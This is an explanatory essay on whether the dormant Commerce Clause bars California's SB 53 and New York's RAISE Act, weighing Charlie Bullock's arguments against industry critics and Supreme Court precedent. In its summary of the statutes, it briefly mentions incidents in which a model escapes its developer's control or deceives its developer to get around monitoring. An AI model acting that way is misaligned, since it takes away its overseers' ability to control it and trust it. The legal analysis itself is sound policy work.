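# Charlie Bullock on Whether the Constitution Bars State Frontier AI Laws

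## The state laws, the federal campaign against them, and Bullock's position

American states began regulating the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, usually called frontier models, in 2025. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) that September, and New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois has since become the third state with such a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's survey *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Trump administration wants to eliminate state AI laws that it considers burdensome. Congress has not passed a statute to do this, so the administration has turned to other arguments, including the claim that some of these laws already violate the Constitution because they burden commerce between the states.

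Charlie Bullock thinks this claim would probably fail in court against laws like SB 53 and RAISE. He is Senior Policy Director on the US Law and Policy team at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, and advises state and federal policymakers. His LawAI staff profile, *Charlie Bullock*, lists federal preemption of state AI laws among his research subjects.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

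Early accounts of RAISE describe a stricter bill than the one New York ended up with. The final version takes most of its wording from SB 53. This is clear from comparing the New York State Senate's text of the amended act with the California text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers.

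The central duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how the company handles catastrophic risk. Both statutes define that risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

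The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's capability thresholds, its mitigations, its security for unreleased model weights and its use of outside evaluators. The company chooses the thresholds and mitigations itself, since neither statute specifies them, but a large developer that then violates its own framework is breaking the law.

Any frontier developer that releases a new model must also publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A system card, the technical document commonly published with a new model, satisfies the requirement if it contains the same information. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally,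 every three months unless they arrange another schedule. Both laws prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

The laws differ mainly in enforcement and reporting:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred |
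| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for employees who work on critical safety risks | None in the act |

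"Critical safety incidents" include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The civil penalties in the table apply only to large frontier developers, though smaller ones must also publish transparency reports and report incidents. New York's office can also fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement, and has general power to write rules, including additional reporting requirements. RAISE covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", so it can apply to a company with no office there.

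The confusion about RAISE comes from its slow passage. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, and she signed the negotiated amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original covered models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts. The amendments replaced that test with the revenue threshold, and they also lowered the penalties, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). In March 2026 S&P Global still described the law as creating audit requirements, but the final text contains no audit mandate. It requires developers only to explain how they use third-party evaluators and how far those evaluators were involved.

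When Bullock first defended RAISE against the constitutional claim, in November 2025, he was defending the June version.

### Preemption and limits that need no statute

Opponents of a state law can try to remove it in two ways. One is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate some subject, or it can regulate a field so thoroughly that courts infer that states may not. A federal agency can also preempt by regulation, but as Bullock explains in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025), it can generally do so only if Congress has authorized it. SB 53 includes a clause under which the law does not apply where federal law preempts it. Both states also let their agencies accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own.

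The other way is to argue that the Constitution itself forbids the state law, which requires a court to agree but no action by Congress. One such argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. Another argument relies on the First Amendment, which limits when the government can compel a person or company to speak. Laws that order companies to publish documents about risk are an obvious target for this objection. Congress can authorize states to pass laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid, but it cannot waive the First Amendment.

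### The executive order

A draft executive order on state AI laws leaked on November 19, 2025, and Bullock published his analysis the next day. President Trump signed a very similar order on December 11, and Bullock updated his account in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025).

His starting point is that the order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". An executive order is not a statute. A president can use one to announce policy and to instruct federal officials, but generally cannot displace state law by decree, and this order did not purport to. What it did was send several agencies looking for other means:

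- The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, on the ground that their laws violate the dormant Commerce Clause, conflict with existing federal regulations, or are unlawful for some other reason.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws.
- Commerce was to try to withhold certain federal broadband money from states on that list, and other agencies were to review their own discretionary grants.
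- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to issue a policy statement arguing that the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts some state laws.

Bullock doubts that the regulatory routes will accomplish anything without new legislation. The FCC's proposed standard seems to target transparency laws such as SB 53 and RAISE, but the commission regulates telecommunications, and he says nearly all specialists agree that its statute gives it no power over AI. He thinks the funding provisions have the most potential to affect state legislation, because a threat to withhold grants can deter a legislature whether or not the threat is legal. That threat is weaker against California and New York, which can better afford to lose the broadband funds,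 so the Task Force is probably the more important part of the order for SB 53 and RAISE.

The leaked draft had attacked SB 53 by name, mocked the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks, and blamed such laws on people using fear to capture regulators. The signed order dropped all of this and criticized only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock took the change as a sign that Commerce might leave SB 53 off its list, particularly since most accounts treat it as a light law requiring safety protocols that every frontier developer already publishes. He lowered his estimate of the chance that the administration would target SB 53 and similar laws from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". But the operative instructions barely changed, so the Task Force could still sue California.

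His wording on the constitutional question also changed a little. In November he called the Commerce Clause argument against the laws named in the draft "legally meritless". In December, after further research at LawAI, he called it "legally dubious" as applied to the laws most often cited as targets. He still predicted that the leading state frontier laws would likely survive. He acknowledged that the Task Force might well defeat some other state AI law, such as one that burdened out-of-state developers while exempting local ones.

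### Where things stood in December 2026

The Task Force has operated since January 10, 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). In December 2025, Bullock knew of no preemption suit against the most notable state AI laws. A year later, there is still no reported court challenge to SB 53 or RAISE, from the Justice Department or from a developer. New York is preparing to enforce RAISE. It opened its registration portal on November 10, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Lawsuits have instead challenged Colorado's act and California's separate training-data disclosure law, AB 2013, which Elon Musk's company xAI is fighting in a federal appeals court, as Law360's *Calif.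 Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes.

Bullock argued in 2025 that if existing federal regulations preempted a costly state law, the affected companies could sue without waiting for the Justice Department, so the lack of suits suggested weak claims. But companies also have little reason to sue over SB 53, which requires documents they mostly publish anyway. The lack of suits may therefore have more to do with how little the law costs to obey than with how a judge would rule on it.

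Reports conflict on whether the Commerce Department published its list of state laws by the order's deadline of March 11, 2026. The Next Web reported that it did, and AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* gives the same date and includes SB 53 among the laws listed. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that agencies had missed their deadlines under the order, though the White House had released a separate four-page set of recommendations for Congress in March. The list probably had not appeared by late April, since Axios was reporting specifically on the deadlines and a wiki is weak evidence for the opposite claim. Whether the list has appeared since is unclear.

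Even a published list would leave the laws in force. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out before the deadline that blocking a state law would require a lawsuit and an injunction, which could take months or years. The list could still influence the litigation. According to JD Supra's *March 2026*, Commerce was to look in particular for laws that compel disclosures in ways that might violate the First Amendment, which could describe SB 53 and RAISE. S&P Global reported that two members of Congress, Evans and Langworthy, had asked for RAISE to be put on the list, arguing that its reach makes New York a "de facto national regulator".

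### What Bullock thinks the policy should be

In *AI Federalism* (2025), an essay for the legal publication *Lawfare*, Bullock wrote that frontier AI development is largely a matter of interstate commerce, and that in an ideal world the federal government would be its main regulator. He objects to the way Congress has tried to achieve this.

The essay responded to attempts to impose a "moratorium" on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed one that would have blocked nearly all AI-specific state regulation without adding federal rules to replace it, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Bullock argues that Congress has never settled authority over an important new technology all at once. With aviation and electricity, the division between state and federal power emerged over decades, as problems appeared that nobody could have foreseen. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978,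 it barred states from regulating rates, routes and services, but left in place their laws on airport zoning and on airlines' liability for damaged luggage.

He concludes from this history that the scope of preemption should match the scope of the federal policy that comes with it. In his example, if Congress enacted transparency duties and whistleblower protections for frontier developers, it could reasonably preempt the parts of SB 53 that cover those subjects, but it should not use the same bill to preempt state laws on self-driving cars. He accepts that Congress may sometimes decide that nobody should regulate an area, provided it does so deliberately and understands the category of law it is preempting. He also prefers preemption that expires, and suggests that two years might be short enough.

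The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In *Congress Should Do Something* (July 2026), Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. It would impose transparency and incident-reporting duties like California's, add independent audits, and let federal agencies set minimum standards, which he thinks they could do far better than any state. But he thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, because for three years it would preempt any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

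Some commentators thought that phrase would cover only the three state frontier laws. Bullock would welcome that result and called such a one-to-one trade "a very reasonable compromise", but he doubts that courts would read the phrase so narrowly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same logic, courts might strike down a state law about deployed chatbots if a company could comply only by changing how it trains its models. Bullock is more concerned that the bill would also block laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029, when the risks may be greater and harder to deny.

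New York could in theory use its rulemaking power under RAISE to make the act's transparency duties more demanding, but Bullock concedes in the July essay that "practical and constitutional limitations" may stop a New York financial regulator from supervising California software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could. He does not say which constitutional limits he has in mind. The remark concerns how far New York's rulemaking could go and does not change his prediction about the statute itself.

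Opponents of the state laws can still quote Bullock's description of frontier AI as an interstate commerce issue. It supports their case for a federal statute but helps them much less in a lawsuit. States do not have to stay out of a field merely because Congress could, and perhaps should, take it over. To win under the dormant Commerce Clause, a challenger has to show that a particular state law discriminates against interstate commerce or burdens it too heavily.

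## The claim that state AI laws burden interstate commerce too heavily

### Andreessen Horowitz's argument

The best-known version of this claim comes from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy (2025) argued that several state AI laws impose costs on the national market while doing little for the residents of the states that pass them. Their examples were Colorado's act, a California bill on discriminatory effects of AI (AB 1018), and the June version of RAISE. They published the essay on September 2, 2025, before California enacted SB 53, and do not discuss that law. Bullock presumes that the administration had this argument in mind when it included the Commerce Clause in the executive order.

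They worry mainly about small companies, which they call "Little Tech". A large company already has lawyers who can write safety protocols and deal with auditors, while a startup may not have a general counsel. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which profits fell by 12 percent at small companies and by less than 5 percent at large ones. They also raise non-financial concerns. A small developer that has to assess catastrophic risks may have less time to fix ordinary safety problems, and a rule that makes developers study risks but not benefits could discourage them from releasing useful products.

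They see almost no benefit to weigh against these costs. In their view, RAISE and AB 1018 only require procedures, and it is not clear that such procedures make AI any safer, since a malicious developer could build a compliance department and still sell a harmful product. This criticism is unfair to the June version of RAISE, which, by their own account, also required developers to adopt safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm. It fits the final act better, because that act lets developers choose their safeguards. The amendments that made RAISE cheaper to comply with therefore also made its safety benefits easier to question.

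### Cantaloupes and pork

The U.S. Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church* gives courts their authority to weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its benefits. The company in that case grew unusually good cantaloupes at Parker, Arizona, and took them 31 miles to its packing shed in Blythe, California. In 1968 an Arizona official ordered it to stop shipping the melons out of the state unless it first packed them in approved containers. The company had no shed at Parker. Building one would take months and cost about $200,000, and the company stood to lose a $700,000 crop in the meantime. Arizona issued the order because it wanted buyers to know that these high-quality melons were grown there.

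The Court called this interest "tenuous" and ruled for the company. Its opinion set out the test now called Pike balancing. If a state law treats local and outside businesses evenhandedly and affects interstate commerce only incidentally, courts will uphold it unless the burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The burden they will tolerate depends on the nature of the local interest and on whether the state could serve it as well with less effect on interstate commerce. The Court cared more about the kind of burden than about the $200,000. It was already suspicious of laws that force a company to do work in a state when it could do that work more efficiently elsewhere.

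The Court returned to the test in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Proposition 12, which about 63 percent of California voters approved in 2018, bans the sale in California of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up or turn around, or from those pigs' offspring. California imports almost all of its pork, so most of the cost would initially fall on farmers in other states. Two industry groups sued and lost, after estimating that the law would raise production costs on farms by 9.2 percent. One reason Justice Neil Gorsuch gave was that farmers could give all their pigs more room, keep separate herds for California, or stop selling there.

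Perault and Ramaswamy reply that AI developers do not have these choices. A developer cannot easily leave New York, since another company may build a product on its model and offer it there, and a developer that releases a model openly cannot control where people use it. A developer also cannot publish a safety assessment that covers only the risks in one state. Many AI products are free, so developers may have no price to raise. Perault and Ramaswamy concede that a judge might treat giving a product away as a company's preferred way of doing business, which the Commerce Clause does not protect.

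This is the strongest part of their case. The law firm Arnold & Porter made a similar but more cautious argument in *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for the American Innovators Network, a technology industry group. The firm advised that compliance costs alone are no longer enough to win a Pike case. It thought the best targets are laws that a company cannot avoid by leaving the state or making a separate product for it, laws whose costs the company cannot pass on to customers, and laws that cost out-of-state consumers much more than local ones. The firm did not assess SB 53 or RAISE, and it warned that Pike claims rarely succeeded even before the pork case.

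### Bullock's reply

Bullock answers the a16z argument in a few paragraphs, which are nearly identical in his November and December commentaries. He softened his verdict from "meritless" to "dubious" in December without changing his reasoning. Both times he said LawAI intended to publish a more thorough analysis in the coming weeks. It is unclear whether LawAI did.

Bullock begins with discrimination, meaning state laws that favor local businesses over outside competitors. All the Justices in the pork case accepted that states may not do this. Bullock points out that even people who make the burden argument usually admit that the AI laws they dislike do not discriminate. Perault and Ramaswamy say that few recent proposals discriminate explicitly, though they suggest that large companies might capture state legislatures and use regulation to keep out-of-state competitors out. That theory does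 not fit SB 53 very well, because the law's heaviest duties fall on the largest developers, several of which are based in California.

Under RAISE, New York mostly regulates companies from other states, which might make the law look more suspicious. But the Supreme Court upheld a law with a similar effect in *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978). Maryland had barred oil producers from running gas stations in the state, and since it had no oil producers of its own, the ban fell only on outsiders. The ban shifted business from some outside suppliers to others and did not protect a local industry.

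Bullock takes Gorsuch's majority opinion in the pork case to mean that a state law generally does not violate the dormant Commerce Clause unless the state is purposely discriminating. He complains that his opponents often ignore the decision or cite only the dissents. This is not true of Perault and Ramaswamy, who discuss it at length.

Next he argues that the state laws should survive even under Pike. The Court said in that case that it was not dealing with "state legislation in the field of safety", where it had long accepted local regulation. Arizona's law was meant to get the state credit for its melons, while California and New York say theirs are meant to prevent mass deaths. That difference is real, but a state cannot win just by calling its law a safety measure. The Court took the phrase about safety legislation from *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945), where it struck down a limit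 on train length that Arizona had defended on safety grounds. In a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a panel discussion among appellate lawyers, Paul Mezzina described a later case in which the Court did not believe Iowa's claim that banning 65-foot trailers made its roads safer. The train and trailer laws both obstructed interstate transport, which courts protect more strictly than most other commerce.

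Finally, Bullock addresses the claim that RAISE would do little for safety. He calls this "transparently, a policy judgment", and one that New York's legislature rejected by a large majority. He doubts that a federal court would overrule the legislature, and quotes Gorsuch's remark that "policy choices like these usually belong to the people and their elected representatives".

Bullock's example of a state AI law that courts would probably strike down is one that exempts local developers to give them an advantage, which is discrimination. He adds that he has not read every state bill.

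### How the Justices divided

The vote in the pork case was more complicated than Bullock's summary suggests. Barnett and Blackman (2023) reprint the opinions in edited form in a casebook supplement. On the Pike claim, the Justices divided as follows:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Can courts weigh the costs of a law like Proposition 12 against its benefits? | Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
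| Did the pork producers plausibly allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Barrett | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
| Should the courts dismiss the suit? | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson |

Five Justices agreed that the producers should lose, but for different reasons. Sotomayor and Kagan relied only on the complaint's failure to show a substantial burden. Barrett thought the complaint did show one, but that courts could not weigh a moral objection to cruelty against economic costs. Gorsuch and Thomas accepted both reasons.

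Bullock's general reading of the majority opinion is fair. In the parts that all five justices in the majority joined, Gorsuch called the rule against discrimination the "very core" of the doctrine, treated Pike mainly as a way to detect hidden discrimination, and urged "extreme caution" before a court blocks a state law. But the same five left the "courtroom door open" to suits over burdens from laws that don't discriminate. Sotomayor wrote separately that a Pike claim does not fail merely because the challenger alleges no discrimination.

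The sentence about policy choices gives Bullock much less support, because it comes from a part of the opinion that only Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett joined. Bullock accurately attributes it to Gorsuch, not the Court, but many readers will assume it belongs to the majority opinion he has just described. The other six Justices thought judges can do this kind of weighing. Kavanaugh noted that Roberts's opinion, which people call the dissent, states the majority view on this question.

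So Bullock cannot cite the pork case to show that judges should not second-guess a legislature's view of costs and benefits. He can still argue that they will rarely do it. Sotomayor called the task "difficult and delicate" and advised courts to be cautious. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank critical of state overreach, has noticed the same reluctance. It complained in *Comment State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) that the Court was retreating from its traditional role in policing state laws, and it asked Congress and the executive branch to step in instead.

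Only four Justices joined the passage that found Proposition 12's burden insufficient, and five disagreed. That vote is more useful to challengers than their own lawyers have suggested. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that a majority found the burden insufficient, and Arnold & Porter treated the passage as the opinion of the Court. Lower courts may still have to follow the four, under a rule for deciding which reasoning controls when no majority agrees. Kavanaugh, who disagreed with the four, thought their reasoning controlled, but he added that a better-pleaded suit against a law like Proposition 12 could succeed. Mezzina told the a16z panel that this leaves a trial judge in a "tricky position".

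### SB 53 under the Pike test

No court has applied Pike to SB 53, so any answer is a prediction based on earlier cases. A challenger would first have to prove a substantial burden on interstate commerce. That would require evidence of the costs the law adds to what developers already spend, and probably also evidence of harm to the market as a whole.

It is hard to argue that SB 53 imposes a large cost. The a16z essay is mostly about startups, but the law's main duties apply only to developers above a $500 million revenue threshold. The smaller developers it covers are training frontier models, which a startup on a small budget is unlikely to do. In the pork case, the producers alleged a 9.2 percent increase in production costs and $290 million to $348 million in new capital spending, and four Justices thought even that was not enough. Revenue is not the same as production cost, but as a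 rough comparison, 9.2 percent of $500 million is $46 million a year. It is hard to see how a company could spend anywhere near that much on a safety framework and a few reports.

If, as Bullock says, frontier developers already publish such protocols, much of this spending would happen without the law. The burden would then be only what the statute adds, such as deadlines, confidential summaries for the state and penalties for breaking a published promise. A challenger could argue that the benefit to Californians is also smaller, since the law tells companies to do what they already do. California could answer that a company can drop a voluntary policy whenever it becomes inconvenient, while SB 53 requires it to keep a framework, follow it and tell the state when something goes wrong.

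The weakness on Arnold & Porter's list that best fits SB 53 is that a developer may be unable to escape the law. Perault noted during the panel that the statute has no provision limiting it to models developed or deployed in California. This could matter to the Justices who sided with Roberts, because he stressed that Proposition 12 would force changes on farmers who did not want to sell in California. Another panelist, Allon Kedem, pointed out that courts might read a law with no stated geographic limit as covering only in-state activity, to avoid the constitutional problem.

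A developer also cannot write a separate framework for California, but it does not really need one, because it can publish the same document everywhere. Unlike Arizona's order, SB 53 does not require a company to move work into the state. The other weaknesses on the list do not fit SB 53 well either. A company with half a billion dollars in revenue has paying customers, and there is no obvious reason why those in Ohio would bear more of the cost than those in California.

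Challengers might have a stronger argument if they compared AI to trucks and trains. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* that AI is far more involved in interstate commerce than older technologies were, and that the pork case is a poor analogy. Courts have struck down state transport rules that conflicted with those of neighboring states, and AI developers could face similar conflicts as more states regulate AI. For now the conflicts are small. For example, a company that meets New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents will normally meet California's too.

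If a court found a substantial burden, it would weigh that burden against the law's benefits. California would argue that the law helps prevent deaths and billion-dollar losses, and that disclosure is about the mildest way to do so. A challenger would argue that the risks are speculative and that paperwork does not prevent them. But under Pike, a law fails only if its burden is *clearly* excessive relative to its benefits, and the pork producers themselves conceded that states may often legislate against health risks that people do not yet fully understand.

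SB 53 is more vulnerable than Proposition 12 in one respect. Barrett refused to weigh a moral interest against money, but deaths and property damage are easier to compare with compliance costs, so a judge who shared her view might be willing to weigh them in an AI case. California would probably still win, because the law's burdens are so small. William Jay, also on a16z's panel, was concerned about state laws that forbid a company to market a model until it has filed disclosures, but he acknowledged that if courts were only balancing benefits and burdens, the disclosure requirement "might not be a huge obstacle". RAISE is a little more vulnerable than SB 53, because it adds registration and fees, and because New York can create new reporting duties by regulation.

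California could still need years to win. Arnold & Porter notes that courts often let Pike claims proceed to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, even though the claims rarely succeed.

### Whether the Justice Department can bring the case

The discussion so far assumes that a court would hear the suit, but the legal scholar Bernard Bell argues that it should refuse if the Justice Department brings the case. He made this argument in three posts for the *Yale Journal on Regulation* in late 2025, after the draft executive order leaked and before Trump signed the final one. In *Eliminating State Law "Obstruction" of National Artificial Intelligence Policy ─ Part I*, he observes that dormant Commerce Clause suits usually come from businesses that a state law has harmed. He recalls few if any brought by the executive branch, though he did not research the point systematically.

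Bell objects that these suits would shift power from Congress to the president. The Senate had already rejected a moratorium on state AI laws that year. If the president can ask a judge to strike down those laws for burdening interstate commerce too heavily, he no longer has to persuade Congress to act. If the judge agreed, Congress would have to pass a statute to restore the laws. Bell objects only to suits against nondiscriminatory laws, and he would still let the government sue where a federal statute or an authorized regulation preempts a state law.

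Bell relies on the political question doctrine to keep these suits out of court. Under that doctrine, judges decline to decide issues that the Constitution leaves to the other branches or that they have no workable standard for deciding. In *Part III*, he argues that both grounds apply, because the Constitution assigns interstate commerce to Congress and Justices have often doubted whether judges can apply the Pike test.

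Bell admits that the political question doctrine is an odd fit. A political question is normally off limits to every plaintiff, yet Bell would let a company bring a claim that he would deny to the government. Courts usually exclude a particular plaintiff through the doctrine of standing, which requires that the plaintiff have suffered a concrete injury. Bell's point about workable standards is also weak after the pork case, in which six Justices said that courts can do the balancing. If Pike gives a judge enough guidance to decide a developer's suit, it is hard to see why it would give too little when the Justice Department makes the same argument.

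Even if courts accepted Bell's theory, the federal government could support a private challenger. It did so in the pork case, where a Justice Department lawyer argued on the producers' side as a friend of the court. But it would need a company willing to sue, and so far no developer has challenged SB 53 or RAISE.

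## The claim that states are regulating beyond their borders

Some critics of state frontier AI laws say California and New York are controlling what companies do in other states, a problem lawyers call extraterritoriality. This objection could apply even to a law that costs almost nothing to obey.

### One model for every state

A developer trains a frontier model once, over several months and at great expense, then offers it across the country. If a California or New York law changes how the developer trains that model, people in Ohio and Texas get the changed model too, although they cannot vote for the legislators who wrote the law.

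Kevin Frazier (2025), a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, made this case to a House subcommittee in September 2025. He argued that California's pork law had not forced farmers elsewhere to change their whole production process or the nature of their product. He wrote that "a pig is a pig", but that a model trained to satisfy one state will differ from a model trained to satisfy another, and that no lab can afford 50 training runs. He added that all states are equal under the Constitution, so a large economy gives a state no extra authority over outsiders. He would leave the development of frontier models to the federal government and let states regulate how people use them locally.

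Frazier develops the argument in *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, an essay in The Regulatory Review. He treats the RAISE sponsor's statement that the bill would protect everyone in the "city, state, country, and world" as a tacit admission that New York was trying to regulate beyond its borders. That reads too much into the remark. A law that helps prevent a pandemic protects New Yorkers as well as everyone else, and a state still has an interest in protecting its own residents when others benefit too.

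Perault and Ramaswamy point out that the threshold in the June version of RAISE counted what a company spent on training anywhere in the world. They add that its disclosure rules could make a company in Seattle or Austin publish information about decisions made, work done and data stored entirely outside New York. The final act instead bases its threshold on computing power and total revenue, which don't depend on what happens in New York either.

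### Milk, liquor and beer

This objection rests mainly on three Supreme Court cases about prices. In *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), New York had barred milk from other states unless the farmers were paid the minimum price that New York guaranteed its own farmers. In *Brown-Forman* (1986), New York made liquor distillers affirm every month that their prices there were no higher than their prices elsewhere. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), Connecticut imposed a similar rule on out-of-state beer merchants, based on their prices in neighboring states. The Court ruled against the state each time. In *Healy*, it criticized laws with the "practical effect" of controlling commerce wholly outside the state.

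The pork producers argued that these cases established an "almost per se" ban on state laws that control commerce elsewhere. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Gorsuch wrote for the majority that all three laws had deliberately deprived outsiders of a competitive advantage, such as lower costs. He also pointed out that many state laws, and maybe most, influence behavior in other states. Income taxes lead people to move, and environmental rules affect where companies build factories. The four Justices who wanted the pork producers' suit to continue also rejected the near-automatic ban, so the Court was unanimous on this point.

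Frazier's contrast between pigs and models does not overcome that ruling. The Court rejected the proposed ban as a matter of law, without deciding whether California's rule controlled farming elsewhere. It later discussed how farmers could separate their herds, in the passage on Pike balancing. The fact that a developer can train only one model is therefore evidence of a heavy burden, but it does not by itself make a law unconstitutional.

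### What the pork case left open

The Court accepted limits on whom a state can regulate and where. Gorsuch wrote that judges must sometimes decide where one state's authority ends and another's begins, and that they have long used the Constitution's structure and principles of "sovereignty and comity" to do so.

In a footnote, the Court discussed *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which four Justices relied on the dormant Commerce Clause to reject an Illinois securities law. That law directly regulated transactions wholly outside Illinois, including those by people with no connection to the state. The Court distinguished this from a law that regulates sales inside a state and has effects elsewhere. It also noted doubts about whether *Edgar* was a Commerce Clause case.

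Some territorial limit survives, but its source is unclear. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, concluded that the dormant Commerce Clause would no longer serve as a "Territoriality Clause", though even Gorsuch assumed that something in the Constitution must limit states' territorial reach. Frazier concedes in The Regulatory Review that there is "little consensus" about where the limit comes from.

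### Minnesota's drug-pricing law

Challengers got a more useful precedent in June 2025. Minnesota had prohibited manufacturers from excessively raising the price of generic and off-patent drugs that were eventually sold to someone in the state. Manufacturers mostly sell to national wholesalers, and neither the manufacturers in the suit nor the three largest wholesalers were Minnesota companies. The state conceded that it could penalize a Colorado manufacturer for the price charged to a New Jersey distributor if the drugs later ended up in Minnesota.

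The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit held in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* that Minnesota's law was probably unconstitutional. The court read the pork case as leaving the old price rulings intact and compared Minnesota's law to the one in *Edgar*. Minnesota argued that a nondiscriminatory law should normally survive. The court answered that a challenger need not show discrimination when a state controls the price of transactions wholly outside its borders.

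Bloomberg Law (2025) reported that the court refused in August to rehear the case. In November, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2025) permanently blocked the state from applying the law to sales outside Minnesota. The judgment does not stop Minnesota from applying the law to sales inside the state.

The decision does not bind courts in California or New York, and its reasoning is about prices. But similar arguments have succeeded against at least one law that does not set prices. In February 2025, a federal trial court in California ruled that a California law prohibiting certain settlement agreements violated the dormant Commerce Clause. Jay (2025), the drug makers' lawyer and a member of a16z's panel, told the Eighth Circuit about that ruling.

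### Where the duties in SB 53 and RAISE apply

Whether SB 53 and RAISE look more like the pork law or the Minnesota law depends on what triggers each duty and what the company then has to do.

| Duty | Trigger | Does the company have to change what it does in other states? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Being a large frontier developer | Yes, if its work there departs from its own framework |
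| Publish a transparency report | Releasing a new model | No, it has to describe the model |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Using models inside the company | No, but the use may take place entirely elsewhere |
| Report critical safety incidents | An incident | No, but the incident may happen elsewhere |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Making a public statement | In effect yes, since the public everywhere can read it |
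| Protect whistleblowers (SB 53) | Employing people who work on critical safety risks | Only if California applies the rule to staff elsewhere |
| Register and pay fees (RAISE) | Being a large frontier developer | No |

The conditions that trigger the laws' duties support the critics' claim. None of SB 53's duties expressly depends on a sale in California. RAISE requires some connection to New York, but a model that operates there only "in part" is enough, and the duties then cover work the company does anywhere. The required summaries of risks from internal use are probably the most vulnerable to this challenge. A company could run an unreleased model in a Texas data center, never offer it to anyone in California, and still have to tell California about the risks.

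It helps the states that SB 53 and RAISE, unlike Minnesota's limit on the price in a deal between two out-of-state parties, do not set the terms of any deal or tell a developer how to train a model. The closest they come is requiring a developer to follow its framework, which could affect safety work in any state, but the developer writes the framework itself. The other duties mostly involve disclosure. In the pork case, Gorsuch's examples of ordinary laws with effects elsewhere included securities requirements, franchise laws and charitable registration, which often require disclosure too.

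California has a further advantage because several leading developers are based there. A state that regulates a company at its own headquarters is not regulating beyond its borders, even if the company's customers live in Ohio. New York has fewer developers, so it has to rely more on the fact that companies offer their models to New Yorkers. For a company with $500 million in revenue and customers across the country, that fact should usually be enough to distinguish *Edgar*.

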